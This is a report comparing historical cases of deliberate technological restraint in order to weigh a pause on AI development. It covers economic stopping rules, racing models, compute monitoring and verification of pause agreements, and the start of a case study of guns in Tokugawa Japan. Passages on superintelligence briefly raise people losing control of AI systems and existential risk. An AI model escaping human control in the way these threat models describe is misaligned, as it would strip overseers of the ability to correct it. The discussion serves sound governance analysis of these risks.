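# Do Rich, Secure Societies Sustain Deliberate Technological Restraint, and What Enforces It?

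## What technological restraint is and how the cases are compared

Technological restraint is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that is within reach and would benefit its users. Governments, professions and religious communities have practised it. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms, the United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons, and Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. The question is whether wealth and security help a society keep to such decisions, and what enforces them when someone stands to gain by breaking them.

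Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this a practical matter. In September 2026, the heads of the rival American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a pause in AI development, according to Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). A pause is of little use unless it lasts, and the leading AI powers, already rich by historical standards, may grow much richer from AI during it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China put off the most powerful systems until 2040 and the economy still roughly doubles every year. People growing rich that fast might find waiting easy because they already have most of what they want, but they might also give up more with each year they wait.

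### Why some researchers want a pause on AI

The systems that most worry supporters of a pause do not exist yet. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, and several leading companies have set out to build it. One likely route is to automate AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how this could work. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. As they take over more of the research, each generation adds to the workforce that designs the next, and years of progress could shrink into months. Good ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress, but on the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the growing workforce more than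 offsets this. On those estimates, once AI does all of the research, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half, provided no other bottleneck appears. They call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed.

People could then lose control of the systems, or one state or company could gain power that nobody else could check. The most extreme risk is existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Reuters reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a figure of more than 10% within a decade. Both figures are personal judgements, and there is no record of past human extinctions to calibrate them against.

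A pause would allow more time for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little sense in the pause that an open letter proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the problem from the weak models of that time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which models how a regulator should act while still learning about a risky technology, also calls the 2023 letter premature in hindsight. Its model does, however, give a general reason for restraint, since a society that holds back now can still stop later if it learns that the technology is too dangerous.

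Most plans for a pause rely on controlling compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats monitoring these chips as feasible, in large part because very few factories can make them. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime in which all large clusters of AI chips, and all new chips, would have to be in monitored data centres. The regime would also restrict research, because a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips.

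### Restraint, relinquishment and pause

Relinquishment is restraint that the people who impose it intend to last, and it includes giving up a technology already in use. A pause is restraint that they intend to end once a stated condition holds or a stated time has passed. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, calls for a pause. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Neither condition has a deadline, so if scientists never reached that consensus, the pause would become relinquishment without anyone having decided on it.

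Amodei's proposal is milder, because companies would keep the technology but develop it more slowly than they could. He writes in his essay that pacing does not mean halting model training, although Reuters described the companies' appeal as a call for a pause.

The definition excludes technologies that failed or were unprofitable. A firm that drops a product because nobody buys it is not exercising restraint. A rough test is whether somebody with no scruples and no fear of punishment would have gone ahead. The test is harder to apply when restraint has itself raised the price. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight raises the cost of building an American nuclear plant by a factor of ten. A utility that now rejects a reactor as too expensive is making an ordinary business decision, but earlier restraint helped make the reactor expensive.

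### From one admired example to lists of cases

Much of the present discussion goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy (2000), a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would produce things able to copy themselves, so that a single accident or malicious person could do enormous harm. He considered building defences but judged that they would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

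Joy drew hope from his main historical example, the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons on its own and without preconditions. On his account, its leaders saw that the weapons would take enormous effort to create and that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because government laboratories had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, while companies were pursuing the new technologies for profit. He added that inspection is harder the more closely a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

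Whether such developments are inevitable is partly a historical question, and one example cannot settle it. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, surveys many publicly documented cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built something that looked promising at the time. Maas defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology, which is close to relinquishment as defined above. The cases include "death dust" radiological weapons, the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet.

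Only some of these cases are restraint in the strict sense. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme, and cost helped end work on the atomic aircraft. Maas acknowledges this, and finds that real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure drove the decision in "a few cases". Those cases still count against the view that societies always build what they can. Maas is cautious about the prospects for restraint on AI, because the conditions that helped in the past, such as a long development path with nothing to sell along the way, are weak or missing.

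AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, set a stricter entry test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then choose a promising one, estimate the value given up and record what caused the restraint. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed eleven plausible cases the project had not yet examined and three it had investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

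Joy's favourite example probably fails the condition about who suffers the harm, since on his account the United States gave up biological weapons to protect itself. Superintelligence fits the condition poorly too. If it killed everyone it would kill its developers, so an AI company that held back would meet the condition mainly if its leaders doubted the danger but gave way to people who believed in it. The broader definition used here includes restraint whether the feared harm would fall on those holding back or on others, but it requires asking about motive in each case.

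### The questions put to every case

This report compares six cases, using the same questions for each: guns in Tokugawa Japan; the Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern machinery; nuclear power in rich democracies; genetically modified crops in Europe; the treaties on biological and nuclear weapons; and the limits on human cloning and on gene editing that children would inherit. The Tokugawa case comes from Maas's survey, and four of the others appear in some form on the AI Impacts lists. The Amish case appears in neither source.

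1. How rich was the society? Had it reached abundance, meaning enough wealth to meet most people's material needs with much to spare?
2. How secure was it? Security is freedom from serious threat of attack, conquest or shortage of essentials.
3. How strong was the defection pressure, that is, how much would a member of the restraining group have gained by breaking the restraint?
4. Who were the outside competitors, the states, firms or groups that the restraint did not bind and that could gain from the technology?
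5. What was the enforcement? The word covers anything that makes breaking the restraint costly, from law, inspection and trade penalties to exclusion from a community or the threat of retaliation. Where there was an agreement, what was the verification, the means by which its parties checked on one another?
6. How long did the restraint last, and what ended it?

Defection pressure is the easiest of these to overstate, because it depends on the gain to the person or government that could defect, not the gain to the world. AI Impacts' geoengineering case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that the method would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No government would collect all of that benefit. A large country acting alone might gain tens of billions of dollars a year, which is still a good return but a far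 weaker temptation. AI Impacts regards this uncertainty about who could capture the value as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Critics of a moratorium go further and argue that each state would do better by defecting, even if all would be better off with a mutual halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) disputes this with a game-theoretic model in which, under certain conditions, a moratorium is in a state's own interest. Because the size of the pressure to defect is disputed, every case needs an estimate of it.

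Wealth and security need separate scores because they give different reasons for holding back. Joy's essay argues from wealth when it cites Thoreau's idea that people are rich in proportion to what they can "afford to let alone", and adds that material needs have a limit. It also makes an argument from security, observing that the builders of the atomic bomb were at war with an implacable enemy, whereas the developers of the new technologies were not. This second argument would hold even for a poor country, provided it was at peace.

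Rich countries are often secure, so the effects of wealth and security are easy to confuse. In the biological weapons decision, a rich country gave up a weapon, but the reasons Joy reports all concern safety from attack. Wealth and security can also pull in opposite directions. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a country that leads its rival in AI by six months and then unilaterally stops developing it. In the illustrative calibration, the rival catches up in 12 months. The leader's citizens may be comfortable enough to do without the next generation of AI, but their government would still lose its lead after a year.

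### Biased samples and unfinished histories

The cases that come to mind first are a poor sample. Maas points out that people remember frightening new weapons and failed arms control better than technologies that nobody built. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology that the United Nations never adopted. Fewer people remember that states dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Once a technology has gone unbuilt for long enough, people also assume that it would never have worked. For these reasons, Maas thinks the survey may undercount cases of restraint.

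Lists made by people looking for restraint have the opposite fault. AI Impacts collects cases in which people resisted a tempting technology, but keeps no matching list of cases in which they went ahead. Its cases can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens or whether wealth makes it more likely. Even if every case on such a list came from a rich country, that would be weak evidence that wealth matters without a count of the rich countries that went ahead. Modern rich states also keep better archives than poor or ancient ones, so they are probably overrepresented on any list. The best remedy available is to compare, within each case, those who held back with those who did not. France and Italy were both rich and secure when Italy banned nuclear power and France did not, so neither wealth nor security can explain the difference.

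Duration is also hard to compare because many restraints are still in force. All three of the investigated AI Impacts cases run "to Present". Suppose four restraints began fifty years ago. One ended after ten years, another ended after twenty, and two still hold. Averaging only the finished ones gives 15 years. Counting the other two as if they ended today gives 32.5 years, which is also too low, by an amount nobody can know yet. An observer can safely say only that half of them lasted at least fifty years. Averaging the ages of only the restraints in force today produces the opposite error, an overestimate, because it leaves out those that failed early.

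It can be unclear when a restraint still in force began. For nuclear power, AI Impacts offers three possible starting dates: 1964, when a planned Californian plant was cancelled; 1987, the year of the Italian referendum; and 2011, when Germany decided to close its reactors. People living under a restraint also have trouble predicting how long it will last. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. This would probably have come as a great surprise, because nuclear power was supposed to be the power of the future.

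A long record of restraint is also weak evidence that it will last if the temptation to defect is growing. In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause AI development while their stocks of compute keep expanding. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frontier. This leaves the other country less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In the worked example, with the cost of monitoring held fixed, the agreement is worth keeping for both sides until month 18.9. An observer in month 18 would see a year and a half of full compliance and might well expect it to continue. The length of a restraint is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the pressure to defect changed over that time.

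## Why growing richer might make a society hold back, and why it might not

Wealth might encourage restraint because an extra thousand dollars matters less to someone who already has plenty, while staying alive matters at least as much as before. People should therefore become less willing to risk their lives for further growth as they get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) turned this argument into a rule for when a society should stop using a dangerous technology.

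### Jones's stopping rule

Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption per person at a rate g for each year that people run it. Each year of use also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. If people run the AI for T years, consumption rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year's consumption, and let death count as zero. The best T is the one that maximises

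e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the rate at which people discount the future multiply the whole expression, so neither changes the answer. One more year of AI puts everything at risk, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). It also adds g × c to consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives the rule. People should keep going as long as

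δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)).

The value of life, v(c), is what an extra year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. He sets g at 10% a year, which is deliberately generous compared with the 2% that Americans have averaged for 150 years. The highest annual risk worth accepting is then 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

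Wealth affects the rule through v, which rises as people consume more. How fast it rises depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the utility of the next dollar when γ is 1, a case economists call log utility, and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. If today's average consumption is set at 1 and today's v at 6, Jones's formulas give v(c) = 6 + ln c for log utility and v(c) = 7c − 1 for γ = 2. Doubling consumption then raises v to 6.7 in the first case and to 13 in the second. The table shows the annual extinction risk that people at different levels of consumption should accept in return for 10% growth.

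| Consumption compared with today's US average | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| The same | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Double | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Ten times | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.015% |

The columns differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, a person's utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never pass 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth. Log utility has no ceiling, so there is always a large possible gain to take risks for.

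Jones calculates how long people should run the AI if it carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. They should stop when v reaches 10, which takes 40 years with log utility. By then they are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% chance. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start, whatever γ is. Jones says both risk figures are made up, and a society unsure whether the risk is 1% or 2% could not tell from the rule whether to start.

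The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Jones notes that much of macroeconomics uses values of γ of 1 or more, and in that range v always rises with consumption. But γ = 2 is a strong assumption, because it implies that when incomes double, the amount people would pay for an extra year of life more than quadruples. With log utility (γ = 1), that amount only slightly more than doubles, so growing richer adds almost no restraint.

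Getting richer makes a society more cautious only if v rises faster than the growth that new technology offers. Suppose people become twice as rich, but the next generation of AI offers 20% growth instead of 10%. At γ = 2 they should accept an annual risk of 1.5%, nearly as much as people today should accept for 10% growth.

The same calculation gives different answers for rich and poor people. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a technology with a 3% annual risk, but the average American should refuse it. Jones expects this split both between countries and within the United States. Surveys that compare attitudes to AI by national income are one way to check this.

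### When the technology could lengthen lives

Jones makes an exception for technologies that save lives and also raise consumption. In a second model, society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year. At γ = 2, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption overnight would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, so that people live to 200 on average, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%.

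In Jones's model, utility has a ceiling, which limits the value of extra consumption but not of longer life. People discount each future year by 2%, with 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying. Halving mortality cuts that rate to 1.5% and makes the whole future worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25% risk. Greater wealth has little effect on this result. As consumption in Jones's formula grows without limit, the acceptable risk falls from 29% towards 25%, but no lower. A very rich society could therefore sensibly refuse a dangerous technology that offered more goods and still accept one that extended life.

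Giving more weight to the future increases the effect of lower mortality. For the AI that brings infinite consumption, again at γ = 2, much lower discounting reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves, because later generations would live longer too. Jones acknowledges that these figures depend on the contestable assumption that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. If extinction is worse than that, the acceptable risk is lower.

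The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the case for longer life much further. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that superintelligence could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would lengthen the average life unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded about 97%. But waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. In most of his scenarios, the best pause comes after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly, and lasts months or a few years.

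This haste depends on people dying at today's rates. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that a medical advance will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI while facing a total risk of death equal to less than ten years at present rates. He also models an extreme case in which mortality falls to the post-superintelligence level before launch. The best pause then gets only modestly longer at a discount rate of 3% a year but lengthens more at 1.5%, especially if the AI starts out very dangerous.

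The discount rate matters because each year of delay reduces the value of success in two ways. Some people die before they can enjoy it, and everyone else cares less about it because it is further off. At present the two add up to 5.5% a year (2.5% mortality plus 3% discounting), and the fall in mortality brings the total down to about 3.1%. With 1.5% discounting, the total drops from 4% to about 1.6%. The effect is also limited because most safety progress in Bostrom's model comes soon after the system exists, so the later years of a pause add little safety.

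Wealth that reached people as better medicine would therefore weaken one of the strongest reasons to hurry. Bostrom expects comfortable and secure people to prefer later launch dates than the old, the sick and the poor, at least if they consider only their own interests. That could prolong a pause well beyond its original purpose. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each new group would have its own reasons to delay it a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this. A pause by one leading developer would end when a competitor caught up. But he worries it could happen if a single dominant actor or an international body had wide discretion over timing.

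Bostrom also lists ways a pause on AI could backfire. One is that it could cause a recession, which might lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources and so increase conflict.

### The risk of standing still

In Jones's first model, the danger ends when people stop advancing the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much of the literature assumes this, although dangerous technologies already exist. A society that froze its technology today would keep its nuclear weapons and its ability to engineer pathogens. If those carried even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 37%, and over a long enough period catastrophe would be almost certain.

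Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can reduce this danger by bringing forward technical solutions, such as better vaccines, and by making people willing to pay more for safety. The second effect could make risk follow a "Kuznets curve", rising and then falling as a society gets richer. The term comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows this path, and environmental economists have applied it to pollution. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. Growing more slowly than that would reduce both consumption and safety.

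An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), shows how the curve arises. In its model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and each year they decide how much of that consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. While they are poor, they give up nothing, so risk rises with technology. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less utility and the future becomes more valuable, so they eventually start making sacrifices that grow faster than the dangers. This works only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, the annual risk never falls fast enough and a catastrophe is inevitable.

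Their illustrative simulation sets γ at 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics. In Jones's rule, that value would cut the acceptable annual risk from 1.7% to about 1.1% when consumption doubles. The simulation begins in 1949, and its annual risk reaches 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65% in the simulation. In the very long run, people let consumption grow by only 0.8% a year, although their technology would allow 2%. This is technological restraint on a large scale, and it lasts because people keep getting richer.

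The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument appears in the forum post *Summary*, objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model because it tied existential risk to consumption, when technology probably drives the most worrying risks. The 2024 model partly answers this objection by letting technology raise the risk directly, but it still relies on a planner who sees the danger correctly and can afford to reduce it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some evidence that societies are willing to pay for safety, finding that models in which they increasingly put it before growth seem consistent with the data.

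How far this counts against a pause depends on what people pause and for how long. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes the 2025 paper to show that pausing only prolongs exposure to danger. The passages it quotes are more qualified. They separate state risk, which comes from existing technologies, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones, and they say permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding dangerous experiments altogether. Faster growth can also raise transition risk if experiments are more dangerous when they happen close together.

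A temporary pause would do much less harm than stagnation. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, ten extra years would add about one percentage point to the total risk, so the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. A pause on frontier AI also would not stop progress in vaccines or power generation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say in the 2024 version of their paper that speeding up some technologies while holding back others may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research.

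### Two rivals instead of one planner

All these models have a single decision-maker, so nobody can gain by defecting. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the planner with two rival firms. Each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does, and a disaster would wipe out both. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with remarks from Davos in January 2026, where Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it.

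The outcome then depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If each learns at once, the race ends at a limited level of technology, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and follow. If there is a delay, each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first, and if the delay is long enough, both may race on until disaster strikes. Distrust can also lead to disaster. In one version of the model, disaster is certain if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, even when both firms are sensible.

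Making both firms richer would not solve this problem, because neither would learn any sooner what the other was doing. A larger prize can make it worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI's expected arrival earlier. Economic growth can therefore make citizens want more safety while also giving their companies more money to race with and a bigger market to win.

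### Values, lobbies and rulers

Political scientists and economic historians have looked for causes of restraint that a planner model leaves out. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, in *The Silent Revolution* (1977), argued that people give priority to whatever was scarce when they were growing up. In his account, people who grew up with hunger or war put order and economic growth first, while those who grew up safe and well fed are more likely to hold "post-material" values, which put self-expression and quality of life ahead of further economic gain. In surveys of Western Europe in the early 1970s, the oldest people overwhelmingly chose material goals, while post-material answers were far more common among those born after the Second World War. Critics argued that inflation explained some of the answers, because one of the material goals was fighting rising prices.

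In this account, post-material values depend more on security than on income. A rich country whose people fear invasion would not develop them, but a moderately prosperous one with lasting peace and a welfare state might. Values also change slowly, as one generation replaces another, so restraint should appear decades after security does and survive a short crisis.

The economist Mancur Olson thought that stability encouraged a self-interested kind of restraint. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that small groups with a shared interest, such as an industry or a trade union, organise more easily than the general public. The longer a society goes without war or revolution, the more of these groups it accumulates, and many of them gain by blocking new technologies that threaten their members' incomes. Olson used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so fast after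 1945, when dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed their old interest groups, while Britain, which had kept its own, grew slowly. On this view, a stable society may restrict a technology that nobody thinks dangerous, and the group that profits from the restriction will do much of the enforcing.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr likewise started from the idea that people who would lose from innovation resist it. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he stressed that Europe was divided among rival states. A ruler who suppressed an invention risked a neighbour adopting it, and inventors who met hostility at home could take their ideas abroad. The government of a large unified empire such as China faced less of this pressure and could more easily let progress stop. On this account, outside competition determines how long restraint lasts, whatever the wealth or values of the people practising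 it.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that rulers may block a technology that could make them richer because they fear losing power before they can enjoy the gains. Innovation often erodes the advantages that keep them in office. Acemoglu and Robinson find that rulers are unlikely to block development if they face strong political competition, or if they are so entrenched that nothing threatens them. The rulers who block it are those who face limited competition but could still be overthrown. Acemoglu and Robinson offer this as a reason Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted.

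Rulers who face a foreign threat have a reason to allow modern industry, because without it they may lose a war and their throne. Russia's government promoted railways much more vigorously after its defeat in the Crimean War. Restraint of this kind protects the rulers, and safety from attack helps it last because they can ignore what their neighbours are building.

### What each account predicts for the six cases

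| Account | Restraint should be strongest where | It should weaken when | Cases it leads one to expect | Cases that would be hard for it to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | people are rich and believe the technology could kill them | it offers much faster growth or longer lives | nuclear power and modified crops refused by rich countries and accepted by poorer ones | guns in Tokugawa Japan, which was poor; lasting limits on gene editing that could prevent disease |
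| Inglehart | most adults grew up in security | a generation grows up without it | opposition to nuclear power and modified crops, led by people born after 1945 | Tokugawa Japan; weapons treaties between frightened rivals |
| Olson | society has long been stable and an organised group gains from the ban | war or revolution breaks up such groups | bans on modified crops, if they protect existing producers | the American decision to give up biological weapons, unless some group profited from it |
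| Mokyr | no outside competitor can exploit the technology | a rival pulls ahead | long restraint in isolated Japan, short-lived treaties between rival powers | open economies that refuse a technology for decades while competitors profit from it |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | rulers face little competition but fear losing power | a foreign threat makes backwardness dangerous | Tokugawa Japan until a stronger power arrives | bans that voters impose in competitive democracies |

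Several of these predictions conflict, so the cases can help test them. European countries that refused genetically modified crops did so in an open world economy, where exporters elsewhere were free to grow them. The refusal should collapse if Mokyr is right and last if Inglehart is. If it lasted, we would still need to know whether European farmers had lost much by it, because a ban could also survive if competition was weak. Olson's argument suggests that a coal industry or some other organised group was behind the opposition to nuclear power, whereas Inglehart's suggests that the opponents were young and financially comfortable.

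The Amish are hard to explain with any account in the table. They live in a rich, peaceful country, but so do their neighbours, who buy the machines the Amish refuse. Wealth and security might help the Amish keep to their choice, but cannot explain why they made it when their neighbours did not.

Jones and Inglehart both expect rich societies to become more cautious, but at very different speeds. In Jones's model, people reconsider a risk as soon as their consumption rises. In Inglehart's, adults largely keep the priorities they formed when young. If AI doubled incomes within five years, the public would become more cautious within those five years under Jones's model, while Inglehart would expect most of the change to come later, from children who grew up with the new wealth.

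## Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa family ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868 as shoguns, military rulers who governed in the emperor's name. Japanese armies had used guns on a huge scale just before the family took power, but the Japanese barely improved their guns over the next two centuries. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which presents it as a voluntary return to the sword. Historians of Japan reject much of his account.

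### From the first matchlocks to the Tokugawa peace

In the traditional account, Portuguese traders brought guns to the southern island of Tanegashima in 1543. Historians still dispute the date and whether the guns came from Europe or Asia, according to an essay published by the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity. The weapons were matchlocks, muskets in which a burning cord ignites the powder. Japan was in a long period of civil war, and its smiths were soon making matchlocks by the thousand, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the ministry responsible for tourism. By 1575 a single army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle, and about 20 years later Japan could land 40,000 in Korea, according to figures from Perrin's book that the historian Richard Watt repeats in his review, *A Giant Step Back* (1979).

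The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi united Japan, and in 1588 he ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, an order known as the Sword Hunt. After Hideyoshi's death, Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his rivals in 1600 and founded the shogunate in 1603. It ruled over more than two hundred regional lords, each with a domain and an army. After crushing the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, the shogunate fought no serious war at home or abroad until the nineteenth century.

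The shogunate built up its controls on guns gradually. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, describes a 1607 order that made gunsmiths move to the town of Nagahama and clear every sale with the government. An official approved almost nothing except the shogun's own orders, and the shogunate paid the smiths even when they made nothing. In 1673 its standing order was for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, an average of fewer than 200 a year. According to Jaundrill's *Samurai to Soldier*, the lords could not wage war or greatly enlarge their armies without permission. By 1639 the shogunate had expelled the Portuguese, leaving the Dutch as the only Europeans who could trade with Japan. From 1657 it limited guns in the villages around Edo, now Tokyo, to hunting and protecting crops, and in the 1680s it extended similar rules to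 the whole country.

### Perrin's lesson

Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for over two hundred years after 1637. In Watt's summary, the main reason was that the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, had spent their lives mastering the sword and hated facing peasants who had quickly learned to shoot. The Nippon Foundation essay lists other reasons Perrin gave: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, they despised Western culture, and foreigners already thought Japan too strong to invade.

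Perrin had fought in the Korean War and wanted the story to encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. It reached readers who wanted such encouragement. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called it "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock", and RAIN's *Giving Up the Bomb* reviewed the book together with one on the dangers of nuclear war. Teaching materials from MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) include a question about what students can learn from Japan "to save ourselves from destruction and dehumanization". The example was attractive because the Japanese had made guns in large numbers, won battles with them and then, it seemed, put them away.

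Perrin thought the story of guns in Tokugawa Japan proved that people can control technology. Watt accepted the story but did not see how a long peace in a closed feudal country could prove that.

### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians reject the story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reviews their work and finds that people of every class owned guns throughout the period. The first article of Hideyoshi's order listed firearms, but the second mentioned only swords. Officials mainly wanted to stop villagers carrying swords, which were becoming the mark of a warrior. Other orders from Hideyoshi's time let villagers keep guns to shoot animals that damaged crops. The counts below, all from Enomoto, come from domain surveys and registers.

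| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major parts of Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Major parts of Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | over 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 | |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 | 80 that the lord had to keep ready for war in 1633 |

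The Kumamoto count rose by a third during the years when Perrin thought the Japanese were turning away from guns. Shiiba was hunting country, so its ratio of nearly one gun to every two households was probably unusual. The authorities also confiscated villagers' guns, taking 500 of the 1,040 that inspectors found in Matsumoto. Romanchev (2024), in *Guns for the Samurai*, puts the national total at about 200,000 matchlocks in 1840, or roughly one for every 150 people. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, warns that a similar estimate is based on the number of samurai, so the true total could be much higher.

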